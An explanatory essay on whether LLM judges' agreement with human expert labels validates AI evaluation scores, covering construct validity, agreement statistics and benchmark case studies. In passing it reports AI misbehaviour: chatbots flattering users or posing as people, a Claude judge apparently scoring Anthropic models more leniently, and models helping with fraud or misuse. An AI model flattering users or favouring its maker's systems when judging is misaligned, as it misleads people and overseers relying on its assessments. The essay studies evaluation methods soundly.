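# Does agreement with human expert categories validate automated AI evaluation scores?

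## What does it mean to check an automated scorer against human experts?

Developers and outside testers evaluate an AI model by giving it tasks and scoring its output. Scoring is easy when a task has one right answer, but much current testing involves judging open-ended output, such as whether a chatbot's advice is dangerous or how well it reasons through a problem. Modern tests produce too many answers for people to read, so a program scores them. An automated scorer is any program that assigns a label or number to a model's output. An LLM judge is an automated scorer that is itself a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, following written instructions. To show that such scores can be trusted, researchers usually compare them with labels that human experts have given to some of the same outputs.

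Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot helps people commit fraud. It sends the chatbot 1,000 risky requests, and an LLM judge labels each answer "helps with fraud" or "does not help". The judge labels 120 answers as helping, so the company reports a score of 12%. To check the judge, the company asks fraud specialists to label a random 200 of the answers without seeing the judge's labels. The specialists and the judge agree on 190 of them, but this is not enough for the company to conclude that its 12% score is sound.

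The judge's rubric is the set of written criteria it follows. "Helps with fraud" is an expert category, a class of harm defined by people with relevant knowledge. It usually belongs to a taxonomy, an organised set of such categories with their definitions. The reference labels are the specialists' labels, often combined by majority vote. The construct is the property that the company actually wants to measure, in this case the chatbot's tendency to help with fraud. Nobody can observe this tendency directly. Testers have to infer it from signs such as compliance with a malicious request, a point that Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) make about harmfulness in general in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*.

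Real rubrics involve many small decisions. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), an LLM judge graded how strongly chatbots warned investors, from 1 for a very mild hedge to 5 for an unambiguous fraud warning. An answer that told the investor to verify the offer independently did not count as supporting the investment. The researchers had planned to check the judge against human labels on 200 items, but did not do so before collecting their data because the experiment needed the judge's labels in real time. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes alignment with human judgments as the typical test of a judge's validity, whether researchers compute it from scores, rankings, preferences or combined labels.

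### Reliability and construct validity

Testing specialists in education and psychology have long distinguished reliability from construct validity. Reliability is a measurement's consistency across repeats, raters or items. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended concept. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is reliable, because it gives the same reading every time and to everyone who checks it, but it doesn't measure temperature. A fraud judge that marked every answer "does not help" would be reliable in the same way.

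Inconsistent scores, the opposite fault, are easier to spot. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) describe a New York City teacher with over 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching hardly ever changes that much in a year, so the score probably reflected something else. In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, a paper on testing search systems, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) explain that an evaluation must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability alone doesn't make it valid.

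Some LLM judges are similar to the stuck thermometer. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges over about 541,000 judgments. Two judges already in production use gave nearly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated a test, with test–retest reliability above 0.95, but both also showed severe position bias, meaning the order of the answers swayed the verdict.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of how language models reason about human rights cases, found a similar result among LLM judges. When scoring how comprehensive the reasoning was, three LLM judges agreed with one another at 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement, while three human annotators agreed at only 0.09. Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. The study concludes that the judges share a scoring pattern typical of models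 rather than humans. That is plausible, but the annotators agreed so little that their average is a poor standard, and their disagreement probably explains some of the weak correlation.

### Four levels of measurement

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt a framework from political science that divides measurement into four levels. The fraud judge fits them as follows:

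- The background concept is everything people might mean by helping with fraud. It takes in writing a phishing email and coaching a caller who impersonates a bank, and perhaps also explaining a well-known scam to a curious reader.
- The systematized concept is the explicit definition that the company settles on, with the observable signs that count and a rule for combining them. Under one such definition, an answer helps with fraud if it contains deceptive text ready to send or steps that a fraudster could follow, and general explanations do not count.
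- The instrument is the working apparatus: the judge model and its rubric, plus the procedure that turns 1,000 labels into one percentage.
- The measurements are the labels themselves and the resulting 12%.

The specialists, with their guidelines and majority vote, also belong at the instrument level, as a second instrument for the concept the judge measures. Wallach and colleagues note that comparing two instruments that share a definition bears on how well each carries out the definition, but does not test the definition itself. Their running example is text that demeans social groups, which they define by a list of linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal. If that list left out common slurs, annotators and a classifier that both worked strictly from it would agree with each other because they would all miss the slurs.

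Often nobody has written down a full definition. According to the same paper, machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to an instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, offered only high-level definitions, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Harm can also be defined in different ways. Among the five safety benchmarks (standard test sets) that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared, one scorer flags any answer that raises an ethical concern, while another flags only answers with specific harmful details.

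### From agreement to a claim about the model

The company's reasoning starts from 190 matching labels and ends in a statement about its chatbot. Written out, it takes four steps:

1. The scorer's labels match the experts' labels on a sample of outputs.
2. The experts apply the category consistently and correctly.
3. The category captures the harm or capability that the claim is about.
4. The match carries over to the outputs scored later and to the summary figure.

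Agreement directly tests only step 1. The rest need evidence of their own.

A judge similar to the fraud judge shows that success at one step does not guarantee success at another. *ScamWorld* (2026) tests AI agents that browse the web against online fraud, and an LLM judge decides whether each agent detected the scam. Master's students with relevant academic backgrounds labelled 111 responses. The judge matched their labels at 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance matches and reaches 1 for perfect agreement. Replacing the judge with one from another model family changed each agent's detection rate by at most 2.1 points. As far as 111 responses can show, the judge does well on step 1. But only one student labelled each response, so we can't tell whether a second student would have agreed. *ScamWorld* also tests a stricter definition, which requires an agent to name a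 specific sign of fraud, and this version matched the human labels at 0.96. Since both definitions pass the check, it gives no reason to prefer either as the meaning of "detected".

Doubts about the experts themselves (step 2) are old. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the paper that did most to establish the idea of construct validity, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagined a test that treats counting the dots in a printed figure as a sign of "compulsive rigidity." The obvious check is to compare the test with a psychiatrist's ratings. But the psychiatrist might rate an easygoing patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, and Cronbach and Meehl saw no reason to think this a better sign of rigidity than counting the dots. A correlation between the test and the psychiatrist's ratings shows only that both pick up some common factor.

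Fraud specialists' judgments are better grounded because they know how real schemes work. But specialists can still interpret a rubric differently from one another, or share a professional habit of suspicion that the rubric does not call for. Agreement also depends on which people the company asks. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) found that one judge's scores tracked those of an expert panel but barely tracked those of a crowdworker panel on the same texts.

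The category (step 3) can fail in two ways, which Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats as the main threats to construct validity. An assessment may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, or too broad and pick up reliable variation unrelated to it. A fraud rubric written with phishing emails in mind would miss an answer that helps a customer file a fake insurance claim. A rubric that counted any detailed discussion of scams as fraud would mark a chatbot down for warning people about them. Specialists who follow the rubric faithfully will reproduce either fault, and so will a judge that matches them.

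Step 4 concerns the outputs that nobody checked. A measurement applies only to the population its sample represents, and Wallach and colleagues treat ordinary use and deliberate attack as different populations. If the experts labelled answers to plain requests, their agreement with the judge is weak evidence of how well it scores answers to requests disguised as fiction, or answers from next year's chatbot.

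The accuracy of the percentage also depends on the direction of the errors. In the company's sample, ten labels did not match. If the judge had wrongly flagged five answers and wrongly cleared five, it would report the same rate as the specialists. If it had wrongly cleared all ten, the specialists' rate for the sample would be five percentage points higher than the judge's. Uneven errors can also distort comparisons between chatbots. Thomas and colleagues observe that a scorer can match good labels on most items and still rank systems wrongly if its errors fall mainly on one system.

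### What agreement can support

The number of steps that matter depends on what the company claims based on its score. If it claims only that its own specialists would mark about 12% of these answers, it needs little more than a close match between the scorer and the specialists on a random sample. If it claims that the chatbot helps with fraud 12% of the time, it also has to defend the specialists' category as a measure of help with fraud. "One does not validate a test," Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "but only a principle for making inferences." They made this distinction using a test that correlates with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. Once somebody calls it a test of proneness to anxiety, rival explanations of the correlation matter.

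That is still the standard view. In 1995, Messick attributed validity to the meaning of scores and to the actions people take based on them. The testing profession's *Standards*, quoted in *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021), also tie validity to the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Jacobs and Wallach hold that validity is always a matter of degree. Calling a judge "validated" is therefore incomplete without stating which claim and which outputs the validation covers.

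Agreement is some evidence that a scorer is valid. Thomas and colleagues argue that if researchers already know one set of labels to be valid, a scorer that agrees with it is probably valid too. For search results, they would take those labels from people who know the topic and had a real need for the information. The argument depends on the original labels being valid. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparison with a poorly validated measure creates a false sense of security. Their example is COMPAS, a program that estimates a US defendant's risk of reoffending and treats arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Its scores would probably correlate with those of any other program that treats arrests this way, and the correlation would hide the fault they share.

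In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that research on LLM judges has relied too heavily on agreement with humans. Early studies justified the judges mainly by their correlation with human ratings in existing datasets, but many of those ratings were collected with vague instructions and undefined criteria. For one of these datasets, SummEval, people compared five machine-written summaries side by side and scored each from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how three later studies asked LLM judges to rate fluency. One gave no definition, another wrote its own, and the third kept the original wording but mixed in "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The studies also changed the rating scale and had the judges rate summaries singly or in pairs instead of five at a time. With all these differences, a correlation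 shows that the judges' scores and the human ratings rise together, but leaves unclear what property they share.

Researchers still infer validity from agreement with human raters. *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on second-language teaching, reports a kappa of 0.746 between its judge and the majority vote of human raters, and calls this "strong validity evidence". It drew on an unusually large group of 221 practitioners from 45 countries, so the claim has more support than most. But the claim still assumes that the practitioners' criteria capture good teaching.

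*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* is a position paper that draws on a review its authors describe as not exhaustive. Its most detailed case concerns fluency, a looser notion than fraud, and it does not establish that any particular fraud judge is wrong. It does argue persuasively that a match with human ratings shows little about a scorer's validity until someone has examined the ratings. Wallach and colleagues make much the same point to researchers who think that checking against labelled data is enough, calling that a single and very narrow idea of validity.

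A fallible reference can still be a good starting point, as Cronbach and Meehl illustrate with the thermometer. People first associated temperature with how hot things felt, and they took interest in the mercury column because it rose and fell with that feeling. Later it replaced the human sense of heat as the measure of temperature. Different observers got the same readings from it, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists eventually explained why heat makes mercury expand. An LLM judge might in time become better at identifying fraud than the specialists it was first checked against, but the evidence for that would have to be something other than its agreement with them.

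## How are scorers checked against experts in practice?

Published checks work much like the fraud company's, but with more steps. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, describe an unusually complete one. They asked AI models to find formulas that explain scientific data, and LLM judges gave three scores. One was for whether a formula makes scientific sense, one for how much of a hidden equation it recovers, and one for whether a model can recite the published formula from memory. The check ran as follows:

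1. Define the categories. For each of 118 problems, the researchers drew up a checklist from the scientific literature. An item might require that a formula never gives a negative value. For the hidden equations they set five levels, from unrelated to full recovery.
2. Sample some outputs. They took 135 outputs for each score, 15 from each of nine models, and spread them across the judge's own score levels so that rare and borderline cases would appear.
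3. Collect expert labels. Five researchers with scientific training labelled every item blind, meaning that they saw neither the judge's label nor the name of the model.
4. Combine the labels into a reference label. The majority label counted, or the median if there was no majority.
5. Run the scorer on the same items. In this study the judges had already done so, because the sample drew on their scores.
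6. Compute the agreement. Cohen's kappa came to 0.77 for memory, 0.82 for the checklists and 0.84 for the hidden equations.
7. Compare it with the human ceiling, the agreement that the experts reach with one another. Pairs of experts agreed at 0.62 to 0.88 for memory, 0.82 to 0.91 for the checklists and 0.74 to 0.90 for the equations.
8. Score everything else automatically. The judges' figures fell within the experts' ranges, and the researchers concluded that the judges could score the whole benchmark. For the memory score alone, that meant 8,260 outputs from 14 models.

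Sampling evenly across labels covers rare labels well, but Huang, Liu and colleagues point out that the resulting agreement figure does not reflect agreement on typical outputs. A random sample avoids this problem but may contain few of the cases that matter. At a 12% flag rate, the fraud company's random sample of 200 answers would include only about 24 that the judge had flagged.

Some researchers show experts the automated score before asking whether they agree with it. For *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that detect anomalies, five experts reviewed an LLM judge's work on 370 questions. They saw the correct answer, the assistant's answer, and the judge's score and explanation, and agreed with the judge 93.8% of the time. The researchers considered blind scoring and acknowledged that it reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, but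 they judged it too laborious. Their result shows that experts rarely object to the judge's scores, but not that they would have given the same scores themselves.

Combining labels also affects the comparison with the human ceiling, because a majority vote is easier to match than a single expert. Suppose three experts each label 80% of yes-or-no items correctly and make mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 68% of items, while their majority vote is correct on about 90%. A judge that is also right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, will match that vote on about 74% of items. It appears to beat the human ceiling by six points, even though it is no more accurate than any of the experts.

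The same effect appears in real data. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models generally agreed more closely with the majority label of three human coders than with the coders individually. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of how AI agents coordinate, four experts agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.398 on one of the qualities they labelled, but the judge matched their majority vote at 0.707. The researchers say the difference arises because the vote smooths out individual thresholds, and they count the result in the judge's favour. However, any judge would gain some of that advantage from being compared with a majority vote. The same caution applies to the checklists for scientific formulas, where the judge's agreement with the majority label, at 0.82, only equals the lowest agreement between any two experts.

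No fixed level of agreement counts as a pass. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers agreed with each other at 0.82 on 200 grading decisions, which the researchers called the practical ceiling. Their judge reached 0.69 with one reviewer and 0.64 with the other. They accepted it partly because it erred towards leniency, which they preferred to strictness in a test meant for ranking models. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, the judge's agreement with an expert was only 0.52 on one category. This was close to the ceiling only because agreement between two experts was also low, at 0.54.

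### Who the experts are

"Agreement with experts" can refer to very different people. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, involved specialists from an early stage. It tests chatbots on 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's news report *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The doctors also wrote more than 48,000 criteria, each tied to a particular conversation and worth a number of points. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, gives the example of a woman nervous about starting insulin. An answer gains seven points for explaining how to monitor her safety and loses eight for making up clinical information. An LLM judge checks the answer against each criterion separately, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum available.

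To check its judge, GPT-4.1, OpenAI had doctors decide whether a fixed set of answers met particular criteria. It compared the judge's decisions with more than 60,000 of theirs, using a statistic called macro F1. For each label, "met" and "not met", F1 combines the share of the judge's uses of the label that were right with the share of true cases it found. Macro F1 averages the two results so that the more common label does not dominate. OpenAI concluded that the judge agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another.

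That conclusion is about GPT-4.1. Inspect Evals uses GPT-4o mini as its default judge, and kept it after a trial of three judges on the same check found no statistically significant difference between them. On the criteria that doctors agree on most, its version of the benchmark gave OpenAI's o1 an error rate of 20% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 19%, compared with 8% for both in OpenAI's own results. Its runs covered only 250 conversations and used a later version of Gemini, so the change of judge may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is large enough that a check on one judge should not be assumed to apply to another.

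The check also doesn't explain why doctors who wrote their own answers without AI help scored 0.13 out of 1, while o3, one of OpenAI's models at the time, scored 0.60. OpenAI notes that doctors do not normally write chat-style replies to medical questions. Their low score may therefore reflect an unfamiliar kind of writing more than poor medicine. The check can't determine whether this is so, because it measures only agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion.

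*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses 809 measures of whether chatbots support or undermine people's wellbeing. For 18 of these measures, 19 outside experts in fields such as psychology and communication reviewed conversations. The automated judge matched the majority expert verdict in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667.

The "majority" verdict may often be one expert's opinion, since 126 of the 162 conversations reviewed had a single reviewer. On the other 36, pairs of experts gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the measure. The paper does not report how many cases the 83.3% is based on. It could be 30 matches out of 36, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 92%, or 135 out of 162, with an interval of about 77% to 88%.

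The experts also judged whether the conversations properly tested the measure, a step most checks omit. They said yes in 20 of 33 assessments, were unsure in ten and said no in three. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that agreement on a score does not establish whether a measure captures its construct, and that a review of this size does not validate all 809 measures.

In other projects, experts define the categories but other people do the labelling. *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for behaviours that may encourage unhealthy attachment, such as flattery or posing as a person. The researchers developed the list of behaviours with psychologists and people who work on safety at AI companies. To check the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, six members of their own research group labelled 90 responses, with two people labelling each. The judge agreed with individual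 annotators at a kappa of 0.71, and the annotators agreed with one another at 0.76. The researchers concluded that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

This comparison is fairer than one with a majority vote, because both figures come from pairs of individual raters. But the researchers had revised the rubrics until the judge's verdicts matched their own reading of each behaviour, so the result is good evidence that the judge applies the researchers' reading and weaker evidence that it would agree with the psychologists.

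A second study, with 20 new responses for each of nine behaviours, found that agreement varied between behaviours. Overall, the judge's agreement with the annotators was 0.65, compared with 0.73 among the annotators themselves. On flattery the figures were 0.44 and 0.76, a gap that was not visible in the first study's single figure. Twenty responses per behaviour is a small sample, but two other judges also fell far short of the annotators on flattery, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

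Huang, Zhu and colleagues then had the other two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rescore the responses. All three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.96 between any two rankings. The rates of rule-breaking varied much more between judges. Claude Opus 5.5 was scored as breaking the rules in 28.5% of checks when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge and in 41.2% when GPT-5.4 was. These results therefore support claims about which chatbot behaves better more strongly than claims about how often any of them misbehaves.

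### A small check and a different kind of test

Anthropic's Bloom is a tool that generates test conversations for any behaviour a researcher describes. A judge model scores each conversation from 0 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present. To choose a judge, Anthropic scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared those scores with the scores from 11 models. It used Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. GPT-5 reached 0.47, and the weakest model, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 0.23. Anthropic's announcement doesn't report how well human scorers agreed with each other, so the models' correlations can't be compared with agreement between people.

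With only forty transcripts, chance could also shift the correlation considerably. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation to a scale on which errors are roughly symmetrical, where 0.86 becomes 1.29. The margin on that scale is 1.96 divided by the square root of 37 (the number of transcripts minus three), or 0.32. Converting back gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The method is approximate for rank correlations, and the best of 11 results on the same transcripts probably overstates the true correlation a little. The check still clearly separates the best judge from the weakest, whose interval of about −0.08 to 0.51 includes zero.

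Anthropic also tested Bloom without starting from human labels. Its researchers wrote instructions that gave a Claude model ten unusual habits, one at a time, such as deferring to users, and used Bloom to measure each habit in the altered and normal models. The scores distinguished the two models in nine of the ten cases. For deference, the share of conversations that showed the habit was about 0% in the normal model and about 45% in the altered one. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers found from reading those transcripts that the normal model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

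This is useful evidence because the researchers deliberately changed the property and the score usually changed with it. A judge that responded only to length or tone would probably have failed on several of the habits. But a model following an explicit instruction is likely to show the habit plainly, so success here is weaker evidence about subtle cases. The explanation for self-promotion is plausible, though the researchers found it only after the test had failed.

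### The argument from human parity

Most of these studies rely on the same reasoning. Without a scorer, researchers would hire experts and would normally accept any qualified expert's labels, even though experts sometimes disagree. If a scorer agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with one another, replacing an expert with the scorer does not reduce agreement. Anyone who would have trusted the expert then seems to have the same grounds for trusting the scorer.

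Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that many categories have no answer key, and human judgment defines the correct label. Individual experts do not always match the majority label, so it would be unreasonable to require a scorer to always match it. A scorer is also much cheaper than an expert, which may justify slightly lower agreement.

Two statistical tests make the argument precise without the unfair comparison with a majority vote. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) leave out one human annotator at a time and check, on each item, whether the LLM or that annotator comes closer to the remaining annotators' labels. The LLM passes if, after an allowance for its lower cost, it does significantly better than at least half of the annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

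Omar and colleagues instead collect at least three human labels for each item and compute the panel's agreement, *R*<sub>h</sub>. They then replace one label per item with the LLM's and compute the agreement again, *R*<sub>m</sub>. The LLM passes if *R*<sub>m</sub> + ε > *R*<sub>h</sub>. For a panel of standard size, the default margin ε is a tenth of the human disagreement, 0.1 × (1 − *R*<sub>h</sub>). If the humans agree at 0.60, the margin is 0.04, and the mixed panel must score above 0.56. To allow for chance, the researchers repeat the comparison on many random resamples of the items and require the LLM to pass in about 95% of them.

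Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets, and the LLMs passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35%). Using the best prompt for each pairing raised the pass rate to 47%. Success depended mainly on the task, so an LLM judge that can replace a person on one set of categories may not be able to on another.

Even when a scorer passes, the result supports the argument only if the scorer's errors resemble a human's. Agreement figures count mismatches but don't show their pattern. One fraud specialist may be too strict about insurance claims and another may skim long answers, but when several specialists share the work, many of their mistakes cancel out. A single scorer labels everything, so a consistent mistake affects every result. Suppose the fraud judge and a typical specialist each differ from the other specialists on 5% of answers. The specialist's mistakes are scattered, while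 the judge's all occur when a request for help with fraud is disguised as fiction. Their agreement figures are the same, but only the judge would give a good score to a chatbot that writes scam emails whenever someone asks for a story.

The judges in *Eudaimonia* may show a pattern of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 was more lenient than GPT-5.4 towards every model, but the difference was 5.6 points larger for models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Huang, Zhu and colleagues traced part of this to how the two judges treat well-behaved models in general, which left about four points unexplained for the Claude Opus models. People who label answers without knowing which company's model wrote them have less reason to favour one company. The parity tests average over the whole sample, so they would not reveal such a bias. Researchers can find it only by examining where the mismatches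 occur.

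## What does an agreement figure show, and what does it leave out?

An agreement figure combines several kinds of error in one number, so scorers with the same figure can produce very different results. Suppose experts mark 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers as harmful, and three automated scorers label the same answers. Scorer A finds 60 of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 40 others. Scorer B finds all 100 and wrongly flags 80. Scorer C finds only 20 but wrongly flags none. Each scorer agrees with the experts on 92% of the answers, but A flags 10% of the answers as harmful, B flags 18% and C flags 2%.

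| | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers found (of 100) | 60 | 100 | 20 |
| Harmless answers flagged (of 900) | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| Raw agreement with experts | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Reported harm rate | 10% | 18% | 2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two sets of labels match. It counts every match equally and doesn't reflect the direction of the mistakes, so it is the same for these three scorers, which each make 80 mistakes. Scorer A reports the same 10% harm rate as the experts because its 40 misses and 40 false alarms cancel out. Scorer B reports nearly double that rate, and Scorer C reports a fifth of it. A company could publish any of these rates and truthfully say that its scorer agrees with experts 92% of the time.

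### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement also looks high whenever one label is rare. A program that marked every answer harmless would agree with the experts on 90% of them. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the matches that chance would produce:

κ = (*p* − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p* is raw agreement, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if both raters kept their overall flagging rates but chose which answers to flag at random. Scorer A and the experts each flag 10% of answers. By chance, they would both flag 1% of answers and both clear 81%, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.82 and kappa is 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. The program that never flags anything has a kappa of zero.

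Kappa measures how far a scorer's agreement with the experts exceeds what its flagging rate alone would produce. It doesn't specifically measure whether the scorer gets the total right. Scorer B has the highest kappa because it flags more answers, which lowers its chance agreement to 0.756, but Scorer A has the correct rate.

Kappa also depends on how common the label is. Scorer B flags 100% of harmful answers (its true-positive rate) and 8.9% of harmless answers (its false-positive rate). If half of all answers were harmful and these rates stayed the same, B's kappa would rise from 0.67 to 0.91. If only 1% were harmful, it would fall to 0.17.

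*Reliability without Validity*, the study of 21 LLM judges, reports an extreme case. In RewardBench, one of its benchmarks, a judge picks the better of two answers. The standard software always lists the better answer first, so the correct label never varies and kappa is zero for every judge, however accurate. When the researchers shuffled the order, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this behaviour. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tests judges on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, chose kappa because it handles uneven labels well. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) left kappa out because its labels were deliberately uneven, and kappa can be very low on such data even when raters almost always agree. Both choices are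 reasonable, since a judge that always picks the most common label gets a kappa of zero, but kappa also depends on the mix of labels, so the same kappa on two datasets may reflect different error rates.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* reports Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of items that the two raters mark positive. When a label is rare, *q* is small, so estimated chance agreement is also small and AC1 does not fall toward zero as kappa can. If one rater gave all 50 items the same label and the other gave that label to 49, kappa would be zero and AC1 would be 0.98.

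AC1 is poorly suited to tests of rare harms, though, because it mostly reflects agreement on the common label, and in these tests the rare label is usually the one that matters. Scorer C gets the highest AC1 of the three, although it misses 80 of the 100 harmful answers. The program that never flags anything gets 0.89, equal to B's score. The same study reports PABAK, a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at one half for two labels. PABAK equals 2*p* − 1, so all three scorers get 0.84 and it gives no information beyond raw agreement.

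Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it works with any number of raters, missing labels, and ordered or numerical scales. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is estimated from all raters' pooled labels. For two raters sorting items into categories, alpha is usually close to kappa (0.56, 0.67 and 0.29 for the three scorers) and, like kappa, is sensitive to rare labels.

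### How much of the gap is arithmetic?

*Reliability without Validity* recommends that researchers treat kappa or alpha as the main figure, because raw agreement makes judges look much better than either of these does. Its main evidence comes from MT-Bench, in which people compared pairs of chatbot answers and chose one or called a tie. For all 21 judges, kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points below raw agreement. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511.

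Part of any gap between percent agreement and kappa is arithmetic. When two labels are equally common, chance agreement is one half, and a judge that matches the human label in a share *p* of cases has a kappa of 2*p* − 1. Kappa is therefore 0.80 at 90% agreement and 0.50 at 75%. The gap equals the share of mismatches, 1 − *p*, and either figure can be calculated from the other.

This explains most of the gap on the study's other two benchmarks. Using the judges' raw agreement on RewardBench, the formula predicts an average gap of 8.8 points, and the actual gap was about 10. On JudgeBench, where one of the two answers is objectively correct, it predicts 20.9 points, and the actual gap was about 24.

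The study attributes the large gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement on MT-Bench to the even spread of three labels, but chance matches are rarer with three equally common labels than with two, so the gap should be smaller. With three such labels, correcting for chance should lower a judge's 85% agreement by less than eight points. Gemini's raw and corrected figures could describe the same set of labels only if chance alone produced 69% agreement.

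The more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different items. Raw agreement in the study leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced this benchmark, found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of votes with ties included and 85% without them. If Gemini's 84.9% came from two equally common labels, its kappa would be about 0.70. On that estimate, chance correction accounts for about 15 points of the 34-point gap, and the treatment of ties accounts for most of the rest.

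A similar gap appears between human raters. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that raters on MT-Bench had a raw agreement of 0.827 but an alpha of only 0.478, and attributes the gap to chance agreement. Those figures would require chance to produce 67% agreement, so ties are probably responsible here too. How researchers score ties affects the agreement figure. *Judging the Judges* (2026) counts a judge's tie as correct only if the human label is also a tie, and argues that giving half credit for ties would inflate agreement. In one of its set-ups, a judge called a third of all comparisons ties.

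The warning in *Reliability without Validity* is still sound, even though chance explains less of the MT-Bench gap than the study suggests. "85% agreement" means little unless the reader knows the number of labels, how common each one is and how ties were handled. The figure also depends on which items the judge saw. Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B had similar kappas on MT-Bench, 0.489 and 0.465, but scored 0.875 and 0.283 on JudgeBench.

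### Ranks and levels

Many scorers give a number instead of a category, and a small disagreement should then lower the agreement figure less than a large one. Weighted kappa does this by giving each mismatch a penalty that grows with its size. On a scale from 1 to 5, the common quadratic version penalises confusing 4 with 5 one-sixteenth as much as confusing 1 with 5. A linear version penalises it one-quarter as much, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the researchers state their weights. Weighted kappa also still doesn't separate scattered errors from a consistent tendency to score high or low.

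Spearman's rank correlation, which Anthropic used to choose a judge for Bloom, measures how closely the judge's ranking of answers matches the experts', but not how close their scores are. If experts score three answers at 20, 40 and 60 and a judge scores them at 40, 60 and 80, the rank correlation is a perfect 1.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) can take the level of the scores into account. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items, rather than from differences between raters or random noise. In its "absolute agreement" form, the judge's extra 20 points lower the ICC for those three answers to 0.67. The "consistency" form leaves out constant differences between raters, so a paper needs to state which form it used. Both forms rise when the sample contains a wider range of items, even if the raters are no more precise.

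*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far agreement on the order of scores can differ from agreement on their level. The researchers tested 12 models for their potential to help with chemical or biological misuse, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results from 0 to 100. The defence score measures how well a model resists five rounds of escalating pressure, so higher is safer. The harm score measures how usable the dangerous content is once a model complies, so higher is worse. Three experts scored 50 items of each kind without seeing GPT-4o-mini's scores.

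| | Defence | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| ICC among the experts | 0.912 | 0.853 |
| Rank correlation, judge with expert average | 0.777 | 0.627 |
| ICC, judge with expert average | 0.508 | 0.506 |
| Judge's average score minus experts' | +23.8 | +18.4 |

The judge ranked items in roughly the same order as the experts but scored them much higher. The higher scores made models look safer on defence and more dangerous on harm. Jin and colleagues therefore use the scores to rank models rather than to measure absolute risk.

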